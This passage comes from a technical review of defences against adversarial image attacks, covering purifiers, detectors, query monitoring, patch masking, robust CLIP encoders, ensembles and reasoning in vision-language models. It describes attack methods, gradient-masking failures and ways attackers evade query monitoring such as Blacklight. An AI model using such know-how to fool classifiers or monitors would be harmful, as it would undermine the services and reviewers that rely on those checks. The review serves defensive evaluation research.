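*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds more noise than DiffPure, then steers the denoising back towards a random point near the upload. Steering all the way back to the upload would restore the attacker's change. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture on an H100, so the photo-sharing service would still need about 1,250 accelerators instead of six. With a ResNet-50, its clean accuracy is 76.23% and its robust accuracy is 44.23%.

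Nguyen and colleagues call this a record for both purification and adversarial training, but the adversarially trained models they compare against date from 2019 to 2021. In 2023, Singh and colleagues reached 49.5% with a network about the size of ResNet-50, and AdvXL has since reached 71.0%. NADD's two-point lead over earlier purifiers is also doubtful, because the comparison uses AutoAttack for NADD and Lee and Kim's PGD results for the others. When Nguyen and colleagues ran both attacks on NADD on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack but only 59.52% under PGD. They leave attacks tailored to NADD for future work.

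Denoisers are good at removing fine-grained changes, so attackers have a reason to use smooth ones. DiffBreak, a 2025 attack, makes low-frequency changes that look more like part of the picture. According to *TARO* (2026), it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers, while TARO's own purifier stayed substantially more robust. DiffBreak limits how different the picture looks rather than the size of the change in a norm, so the result doesn't contradict the higher ℓ∞ figures. But it suggests that purification doesn't protect against every kind of attack. *NAPPure* (2025) argues that standard purifiers suit only changes added to the pixel values, and proposes a purifier for other kinds.

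Image size is another practical problem, because most public diffusion models work at one fixed resolution. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers in front of a vision-language model that answers questions about photographs and picks products from web pages. Shrinking each photograph to 256×256 pixels before purification lowered accuracy on questions about written text by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying the full-size photograph in overlapping tiles and taking a vote over 20 runs lowered it by 4.0 points.

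On each shopping page, the model chose one of five products, and the attacker could change one product photograph by up to 64/255, which is a visible amount. The table shows accuracy on 60 attacked pages.

| Defence | Loss of clean accuracy | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker optimises through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Tiled diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
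| The same purifier with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Purification clearly beats compression here, even against an attacker who knows about it. The last column is an upper estimate because the attack ran for 60 steps and averaged only two random runs at each step, far less than Lee and Kim used on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues found that estimating an attack's location or strength gave no more robustness than using a single well-chosen noise level for the whole page. The purifier took 1.05 seconds per run, down from 45.57 seconds for the original 200-step version, with about the same accuracy.

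### Is it easier to reject an attack than to classify it?

A detector lets the system reject an image instead of labelling it. A moderation site could send rejected images to reviewers, and a face-recognition gate could ask for a password. The attacker then needs an image that both gets the wrong label and passes the detector. Detection looks easier for the defender than correct classification, because it doesn't require working out what the original picture showed.

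Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that letting a classifier reject images gives it only a limited advantage. Suppose a system accepts a clean image and labels it correctly, and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within a distance ε. Anyone could use that system to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust within ε/2. The new classifier would search all images within ε/2 of its input for one that the system accepts, and return that image's label.

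This works because of the distances involved. Suppose x̂ is an attacked version of a clean image x, at most ε/2 away, and the system accepts x. The search around x̂ must find an accepted image, because x itself is within the search radius of ε/2. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. Since the system accepted that image, its label must be right.

Nobody could run such a search on a full-size image, so the reduction doesn't give a practical classifier. Its main use is checking published claims. If a detector stops nearly every attack at 8/255 and seldom rejects clean images, a classifier that performs equally well at 4/255 must exist, even if it is too slow to run. Tramèr applied this check to more than a dozen published detectors, and most of their claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known. More likely, those detectors had been tested only against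 weak attacks.

The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust within ε/2, a detector can reject any upload within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. The combined system is robust within ε. In principle, then, allowing a classifier to reject inputs about doubles the size of the perturbations it can withstand.

### Detecting attacks on vision transformers

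*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) uses two features of vision transformers to detect attacks. The attention map records how strongly each patch of the image draws on the others. The class token is an extra item that gathers information from all the patches, and the model bases its answer on it.

ViTGuard hides a random part of the uploaded picture and reconstructs it with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing patches. It then runs the classifier on both the upload and the reconstruction, and measures how far their attention maps and class tokens differ. For a clean picture, they should differ little. If the hidden part contained the attacker's pattern, the reconstruction loses it, and the maps and tokens shift. ViTGuard rejects the upload if either distance exceeds a threshold, which Sun and colleagues set so that 1% or 5% of clean pictures are wrongly rejected.

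The defence adds one pass through the autoencoder and a second pass through the classifier, which is far less computation than diffusion purification needs. Across nine attacks, including some that alter only a few patches, the better of the two measures separated clean and attacked pictures almost perfectly. The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so they don't show how well the defence works with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

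Sun and colleagues report that ViTGuard also withstood an adaptive attack they designed. That is weak reassurance, because many defences have passed their own authors' adaptive tests and then failed other people's. Tramèr's reduction shows that near-perfect detection of every attack within a perturbation budget would imply a classifier almost as accurate against attacks with half that budget as on clean pictures. Even if the false-alarm rate really were 1%, the detector would send a million harmless pictures a day to the photo-sharing site's reviewers.

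### A detector with a Lipschitz guarantee

The October 2026 work on Lipschitz margins, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, starts from a sound theorem. Let q be the margin between an image's highest and second-highest scores. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, then any adversarial example x̂ within an ℓ2 distance ε of a clean image x satisfies

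q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε − q(x)

To turn x into x̂, the attacker has to take the original class from a lead of at least q(x) to a deficit of at least q(x̂). The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 · L per unit of distance, so an attack within the budget ε can succeed only if the margins q(x) and q(x̂) add up to at most √2 · L · ε. A detector can therefore catch these attacks by rejecting every upload whose margin is below √2 · L · ε.

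This gives a full guarantee if L is known. On a 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network, the detector rejected every successful attack, but also 31.5% of clean pictures at a budget of 0.3 and 95% at a budget of 1. It applies the rule suggested earlier for the photo-sharing site, which is to accept an upload only if its certified radius is large enough.

Ordinary classifiers have no useful known value of L, so the simpler of the paper's two practical detectors estimates one for each upload. It runs a ten-step attack of its own on the upload z, within the budget ε, to get a second image z′. It then measures both margins with respect to the class that z received and sets

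L′ = ( q(z) − q(z′) ) / ( √2 · ε )

The detector rejects z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. Substituting the formula for L′ makes the right-hand side q(z) − q(z′), so the condition simplifies to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore rejects an upload whenever its own short attack changes the answer. This test no longer depends on the Lipschitz constant and closely resembles Tramèr's reverse construction, except that it uses a quick search instead of a perfect one.

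Any successful adversarial example lies within ε of its clean original, which gets a different label, so a perfect search would always find a change of label and reject the upload. But it would also reject every clean picture that an attacker could have altered successfully. For an ordinary ResNet-50 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, that is nearly all of them. When the researchers tried an ℓ∞ version on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget of 2/255, it rejected 90.5% of clean pictures.

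The ImageNet results use much smaller ℓ2 budgets and cover 500 images. The table gives results for the second detector, which also searches for a nearby image with a larger margin and uses it in the estimate.

| Classifier | ℓ2 budget | Successful attacks rejected | Clean pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 99.3% | 32.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8% | 53.5% |
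| ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 100.0% | 3.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | 99.0% | 15.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% |

The researchers also tried an adaptive attack that looks for a wrong answer with the largest possible margin. On ImageNet, at most 0.9% of pictures got past the second detector with a wrong label, and 2.8% got past the first. At a budget of 0.5, this attack changed the classifier's answer on 46.6% of pictures, compared with 23.8% for the plain attack. The plain attack had missed many adversarial examples, so the rejection rates in the table were measured on the ones that were easiest to find. The adaptive attack wasn't exhaustive either, because it didn't directly try to make the detector's own search fail.

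The paper also reports that 63% to 80% of successful ImageNet attacks were "certified", meaning that L′ was at least as large as a value calculated from the clean original. The operator of a real service never sees that original, so they cannot check the certificate for a new upload. At a budget of 0.1, the adaptive attack lowered the certified share to 11.6%, although a slower method of estimating L′ raised it to 92.6%.

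The two detectors took 0.19 and 0.42 seconds per ImageNet picture on an older V100 card. At those speeds, the photo-sharing service would need roughly 220 or 490 cards, far fewer than for most smoothing or purification.

### Monitoring queries

In a black-box attack that relies on a service's answers, the attacker may send thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. Ordinary users seldom do that, so the service can look for sets of near-identical images instead of judging each image separately.

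The first such system, from Chen, Carlini and Wagner in 2019, compared each query with the same account's earlier ones. An attacker could spread the search over many accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) compares queries across all accounts, using a compact fingerprint of each picture:

1. Round the colour values coarsely, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Slide a window along the list of values and compute a hash, a short code that depends on everything in the window, at each position. A secret value mixed into the calculation prevents attackers from predicting the codes.
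3. Keep 50 of the hashes as the fingerprint.
4. Flag the query if it shares more than half of its hashes with an earlier one.

A change to a few pixels affects only the windows that contain them, so two steps of the same search usually share most of their hashes. The service can look hashes up in an index instead of comparing each new picture with every old one. Li and colleagues tested eight attacks on several datasets, including ImageNet, and Blacklight detected all of them, often after a handful of queries. The classifier doesn't change, so its clean accuracy stays the same as long as the system doesn't block ordinary users.

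Storage is affordable for a large company. Fifty 32-byte hashes per upload take 1.6 kilobytes, so 100 million uploads a day would add 160 gigabytes of fingerprints, or about 58 terabytes a year. But every server needs quick access to the same index. Deleting old fingerprints saves space, but a patient attacker can then avoid detection by waiting between queries.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a photo-sharing site. Research datasets contain few near-duplicates, but users repost popular pictures, upload several frames of the same scene and retry failed uploads. If 2% of uploads closely matched an earlier one, the system would flag 2 million a day. The operator could ignore pictures that are circulating widely, or act only on long runs of near-copies, but either exception would let an attacker submit some near-copies without being stopped.

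Attackers have defeated the early monitoring systems when they knew how those systems compared queries. Monitoring also does nothing against a transfer attack that needs only one query. It is useful because it makes trial and error slower and more expensive, which matters most for a service that returns a score for every query.

### Masking out adversarial patches

A patch attack can change part of an image in any way but leaves the rest unchanged, which makes a different kind of guarantee possible. A mask that completely covers the patch removes the attacker's changes, and a good classifier can often recognise the object from what remains. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) tries masks all over the image.

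The masks have to overlap enough that at least one of them covers the whole patch, wherever it is. Suppose the patch is at most 32 pixels square in a 224×224 image, or about 2% of the area. A grid of 36 masks, each 64 pixels square, is then enough. PatchCleanser uses them in up to two rounds:

1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each copy whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all the answers for that copy still match its first answer, return it.
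3. If no such copy passes, return the majority answer from the first round.

The certificate applies to any clean test image that the classifier gets right under every pair of masks. There are 666 cases to check, counting each mask paired with itself. If an attacker adds a patch anywhere on such an image, one of the masks will cover the patch completely, so the classifier will get that masked copy right. If the first round is unanimous, its answer must therefore be right.

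If the first round is split, a copy with a wrong answer can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the right answer. The copy whose first mask covers the patch passes, because adding any second mask produces one of the 666 cases already checked. So if the right answer is in the minority, PatchCleanser returns it after the second round. If it is in the majority, every dissenting copy fails and PatchCleanser returns the majority answer.

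On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy was about one point below that of the undefended network, a far smaller loss than other certified methods cause. It works with any classifier, though fine-tuning on partly masked images helps. No adaptive attack within the stated patch size can push accuracy below the certified figure, because the proof covers every patch content and position.

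The guarantee holds only if the patch fits under a single mask, so it doesn't cover the 50-pixel patch in the earlier example. Larger masks would hide more of the picture and lower the certified accuracy. Defending against two separate patches would require more masks and many more combinations. The guarantee also doesn't cover blurring or recolouring the whole picture, since neither is a patch attack.

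Each prediction takes 36 forward passes when the first round is unanimous, and up to 36 more for every dissenting copy. The photo-sharing service would need at least 210 accelerators. An operator with reviewers could skip the second round and send them any image on which the first 36 answers disagree. The proof then requires only the single-mask answers to be right, but reviewers would also receive every harmless image that causes a disagreement.

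PatchCURE, a 2023 successor from Xiang's group, saves computation by moving the masks inside the network. Each value its early layers produce depends on only a small area of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a limited region of their output. The system runs those layers once, masks their output, and repeats only the later layers for each mask. The more layers come before the masks, the faster it runs, but limiting the area each value depends on tends to lower accuracy. Developers also have to build and train a suitable network, so they lose PatchCleanser's main convenience, which is that it works with a classifier the operator already has.

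## Can robustness come from shared encoders, ensembles or more computation at inference?

A photo-sharing service may run several classifiers, such as one for nudity and one for weapons, on the features from a single image encoder. Training each classifier to be robust would repeat the same heavy computation, and most add-on defences slow down every upload. Making the encoder robust once might protect every classifier that uses it.

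### One encoder behind many classifiers

The most widely shared encoders come from CLIP, the method of matching pictures to captions that AdvXL also used. To build a classifier, a developer writes a caption t_k for each class, such as "A photo of a tabby cat". The image encoder φ turns a picture x into a vector, the text encoder ψ does the same for each caption, and the score of class k is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

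f_k(x) = cos( φ(x), ψ(t_k) )

The classifier outputs the class with the highest score. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the developer can add a class without collecting labelled pictures of it. Many vision-language models also use a CLIP encoder to process images.

Systems that share an encoder also share its weaknesses. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) crafted images to fool the vision-language model OpenFlamingo and gave them to another, LLaVA, which has a different language model but the same CLIP encoder. LLaVA's caption-quality score fell from about 115 on ordinary pictures to 25.5 on the attacked ones. With a robust encoder, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same attacked images.

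### Fine-tuning an existing encoder

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues proposed the first method, TeCoA, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). It treats CLIP as an ordinary classifier with one caption per class and applies adversarial training to the image encoder. Across ImageNet and 15 other datasets, TeCoA improved CLIP's robust accuracy by more than 31 points on average.

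Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with this approach. TeCoA fits the encoder to the captions of one dataset, usually ImageNet, and can badly distort the vectors of pictures from other classes. Its loss also depends only on the direction of a picture's vector, so training can change the vector's length arbitrarily. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it can affect vision-language models such as LLaVA, which also use the length.

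Their own method, FARE, uses neither captions nor labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains the new one to minimise

L(φ, x) = max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖ φ(z) − φ₀(x) ‖₂²

The attacker looks for an altered picture z whose vector lies as far as possible from the original encoder's vector for the clean picture, and training pulls it back. If the loss gets close to zero, the new encoder gives clean pictures almost the same vectors as before. A company could then swap the encoder and keep everything built on it. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this also preserves the zero-shot scores:

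| cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t)) | ≤ 2 ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖₂ / ‖φ₀(x)‖₂

If a picture's vector moves by a tenth of its length, no class score can change by more than 0.2. Similarly, the score of a linear classifier that uses the encoder's features changes by at most the length of its weight vector times the distance the features move. Neither bound certifies robustness, because PGD may miss the altered picture that moves the features furthest. A downstream classifier with large weights can also turn a small movement into a wrong answer.

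Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE for two passes over ImageNet with ten attack steps, which took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training.

### Training a robust encoder from scratch

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, suspected that short fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits the encoder to ImageNet. They trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start, using the DataComp-1B collection of captioned web images. The method closely follows AdvXL's pre-training, with a frozen text network and small images at first. Training used about 5.8 billion image samples, more than 2,000 times as many as FARE, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

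The table compares the three approaches in Wang and colleagues' tests. The budget beside TeCoA and FARE was used in training. The last two columns are averages over nine other datasets, including ones of cars, flowers, pets and satellite pictures.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust at 4/255 | Nine datasets, clean | Nine datasets, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L | 75.5% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
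| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1% | 35.7% | 54.8% | 19.8% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 64.1% | 13.2% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

TeCoA does well on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet's labels, so its ImageNet result isn't a zero-shot test. On the other nine datasets, the TeCoA version trained at 4/255 lost 25 points of clean accuracy, while FARE lost 16. Those nine results matter more to a company that wants one encoder for many tasks.

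FARE has higher clean accuracy than TeCoA but is about equally robust. In Schlarmann and colleagues' own tests on 13 datasets, FARE's average robust accuracy at 4/255 was 32.4%, half a percentage point above TeCoA's. The whole lead comes from a medical dataset with two classes, on which FARE scored about 50%, the level of random guessing, with or without an attack. Without that dataset, both averages are about 31%.

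ΔCLIP is far more robust than the original CLIP and matches its average clean accuracy on the nine datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could replace ordinary CLIP in many systems. But the comparison favours ΔCLIP, because it is a larger network that takes images 336 pixels square, and larger images alone can make attacks less successful. An ordinarily trained encoder of the same size might have higher clean accuracy, but they didn't include one. ΔCLIP also does poorly on some of the datasets. On satellite pictures, it has 37.8% clean and 5.0% robust accuracy, while the original CLIP's clean accuracy is above 60%.

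A general-purpose encoder is also less accurate than a classifier trained for one task. AdvXL's ViT-H/14 is similar to ΔCLIP in design and pre-training, but was trained on ImageNet's labels in its final stage. It reaches 83.9% clean and 69.8% robust accuracy, which are about nine and ten points higher, respectively, than ΔCLIP's.

Much of ΔCLIP's robustness carried over to answering questions about pictures when it was used as LLaVA's image encoder. Accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 59.6%, compared with 30.5% with FARE and 0.3% with the original encoder. Wang and colleagues then also trained the whole vision-language model on attacked images, which raised accuracy under attack to 64.9% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. The same training failed completely when they started from ordinary CLIP.

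Most later work has returned to fine-tuning, which takes less computation. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) guides the training with better text. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a new method with seven earlier ones, including TeCoA and FARE. The new method has the best clean zero-shot accuracy on most of the datasets.

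### Combining resolutions and layers

An ensemble may resist attacks better than a single model, because a change that fools one member may not fool the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble mostly from parts of one network, and reported record robustness on small images. Their design has three parts:

1. **Several resolutions.** The system shrinks a 32×32 picture to 16, 8 and 4 pixels square, enlarges each copy again and stacks all four versions as one input. It also adds noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour.
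2. **Several layers.** A small classifier reads the features at each of many layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final answer mostly leaves the earlier layers' answers intact.
3. **A robust vote.** A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores so that no single layer can dominate.

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores, and takes the median or third-highest result for each class. Suppose three layers score "dog" at 2, 2 and 0, and "cat" at 1, 1 and 50, because an attack has succeeded on the third layer. A plain average picks "cat". After the first subtraction, the scores are 0, 0 and −50 for "dog" and −1, −1 and 0 for "cat". The second subtraction changes nothing, and the medians are 0 and −1, so CrossMax picks "dog".

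A combination of three such networks, without adversarial training, had 71.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, at a perturbation size of 8/255. The best adversarially trained models had 73.7% and 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised the combination's accuracy to 78.1% and 51.3%. The CIFAR-10 results came from only 128 test images, so their standard error is about four points.

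If the claims had held up, this approach would have provided robustness with much less computation. One such network needs a single forward pass per image and skips the most compute-intensive part of robust training. Its gains were also larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which suggested that it might do well on ImageNet.

### What a stronger attack found

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single networks with the published code and first reproduced its results under AutoAttack. They then added known techniques one at a time:

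| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
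| The best result from this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

CrossMax was masking the gradient. Each class's final score depends on only a few layers, and small changes to the image change which layers those are, so an attack that follows the gradient keeps changing direction. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average makes the attack's optimisation problem much smoother, and the resulting adversarial examples also fool the original system. The defence's random noise also made the gradient unreliable, but averaging the gradient over many draws largely fixed this.

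Two older tests would have exposed the problem. One plots the loss around an image, and here it showed tall, narrow spikes that gradient descent can't navigate. The other retrains the last layer so that every image is certain to have a nearby adversarial example, then checks whether the attack can find it. The original evaluation's attack found one only 60% of the time, so that evaluation would have counted many vulnerable images as robust.

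Other ensembles have had the same problem, including on ImageNet. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tests an ensemble that picks at random between two ResNet-18 networks. The paper shows photographs on which the ensemble resisted a standard attack with perturbations of up to 4/255, but an attack designed for such ensembles fooled both networks within the same limit.

The re-evaluation itself had a serious error at first. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's change from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255, which easily destroys a picture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and now recommend saving the attacked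 images and checking them with a separate program, which would catch an oversized change at once. The figures in the table come from the corrected attack.

Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under a correctly limited attack. That is still less than half the original claim, and it doesn't contradict the 13.6% because the networks differ. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the adversarially trained versions because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them, so no one has independently confirmed or directly refuted the 78.1% result.

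Fort raises a fairer objection, that the attacked images can also mislead people. At a lecture, he showed two successfully attacked pictures with a short list of possible answers, and most of the audience chose the same wrong class as the model. Bartoldson and colleagues had found that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels, so this surely explains some of the ensemble's failures. It is unlikely to explain most of them, because such images made up only about 7% of Bartoldson's test set, and the ensemble failed on 89% of CIFAR-10 images.

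### Do clear gradients mean a robust model?

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another reason to trust their result. When they changed an image to make their model more confident in a class, recognisable features of that class appeared, instead of the noise that ordinary networks produce. Adversarially trained networks show the same effect. But Zhang and colleagues' results show that a model whose gradients produce recognisable features can still have very little robustness.

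Clear gradients may still be useful for a first check. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the edges in a model's gradient line up with the edges in a picture, which takes one gradient per picture and no attack. The paper tests this method on 38 models, including ordinary classifiers, CLIP-type classifiers and vision-language models that answer questions. For two models of the same type, the method matched attack-based tests on which was more robust 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the five question-answering models, the match was only 73%. A company could use the method to decide which of many models to attack first, but a good score can't replace the attack, as the multi-resolution ensemble shows.

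### Can more reasoning make up for a weak encoder?

Some vision-language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning takes more computation. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that longer reasoning helped a model resist many text attacks but helped much less against altered images. Altered-image attacks on the company's o1-v model succeeded 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested.

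In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). They predict that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked image resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training makes attacked images more familiar, so a model that is already somewhat robust should gain more from reasoning.

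One of their examples shows why this is plausible. They took a photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, that other researchers had altered to fool AI models, and asked three vision-language models to describe it. A separate language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then chose a class from each description alone. Ordinary LLaVA described "a colorful abstract representation of a person swimming", and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. LLaVA with a FARE encoder described a black duck, and Claude answered "drake". The fully adversarially trained version, Δ²LLaVA, described a black bird that was possibly a duck. Claude got this wrong with little reasoning, but answered "American coot" with more. Extra reasoning can improve the answer only if the description retains some information about the bird.

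The coot photograph came from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 ImageNet-like pictures altered by up to 16/255 to fool commercial models. McDonald and colleagues also tested models on the whole set. The smaller models chose from 30 classes and the two large ones from 1,000, so the two groups' scores aren't comparable.

| Model | Clean, direct answer | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
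|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary encoder | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA, FARE encoder | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Δ²LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72 billion parameters | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

Reasoning helped the two robust models about as much on attacked pictures as on clean ones, while it helped the other three only about half as much or less. The two largest models did very badly on attacked pictures, so size didn't make up for the lack of adversarial training.

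On attacked pictures, ordinary LLaVA gained 6.5 points from reasoning and the FARE version gained 9.5, a difference of six pictures out of 200. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the robust models' gains were statistically significant, at a strict threshold of 1%, which makes the contrast sound sharper than it is. The encoder mattered more than the reasoning, since switching from ordinary LLaVA to Δ²LLaVA added 24 points on attacked pictures without any reasoning.

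The robust models were also less accurate on clean pictures. With reasoning, Δ²LLaVA was 9.5 points less accurate than ordinary LLaVA on clean pictures and 28.5 points more accurate on attacked ones. If all errors are equally bad, Δ²LLaVA is the better choice only when attacks make up more than a quarter of all uploads. The Attack-Bard pictures were not designed to fool Δ²LLaVA, so a tailored attack would probably narrow its lead.

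### When the attacker knows the model

McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box attacks, using PGD to try to make each model give a chosen wrong answer, such as "Cube" for the shape of a football. They added a sentence to the prompt that stated the right answer and told the model to trust the text over the image. To add computation, they repeated this sentence up to five times. With a budget of 64/255, the average number of attack steps needed rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA, from 6.7 to 9.2 with the FARE encoder, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Δ²LLaVA.

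This pattern fits the hypothesis, but the number of attack steps is a poor measure of security, since an attacker can run more of them. Engstrom and colleagues overturned the early ImageNet result for logit pairing by running more steps. The perturbation budget is also very large, at a quarter of the full brightness range. On Δ²LLaVA, the successful attacks visibly reshaped the ball into a cube, so the model's answer was partly right. Repeating a sentence that contains the answer is also different from reasoning about a picture, and a real classification service wouldn't have the answer to put in the prompt.

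The experiment closest to a practical system used InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues made its encoder more robust with a short round of FARE training on four H100 chips. They then made the model reason for a fixed length before classifying each Attack-Bard picture. Reasoning for thousands of tokens (word fragments) raised accuracy significantly with the robust encoder but very little with the original.

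However, some of the InternVL encoders were more accurate on attacked pictures before any reasoning but improved less as the reasoning grew longer. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the benefit. Extra reasoning therefore seems to help most when the encoder preserves enough of the attacked picture to reason about but the model still makes avoidable mistakes.

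Accuracy on clean pictures doesn't show which vision-language models will resist attacks. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used PGD to attack LLaVA-1.5 and a smaller Llama 3.2 Vision model while the models answered questions about pictures. Llama was less accurate on clean pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger budgets. This may be partly because Llama had less accuracy to lose.

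Reasoning also takes a lot of computation, which matters for a service with many uploads. McDonald and colleagues let the smaller models write up to 500 tokens per picture. Writing 500 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter language model takes about 3.5 trillion multiplications, roughly 200 times as many as one pass through a large ImageNet classifier. Randomized smoothing with 200 noisy copies would need about as much computation and would come with a statistical guarantee for small changes. A robust encoder adds no computation to a prediction if it is the same size as the one it replaces.
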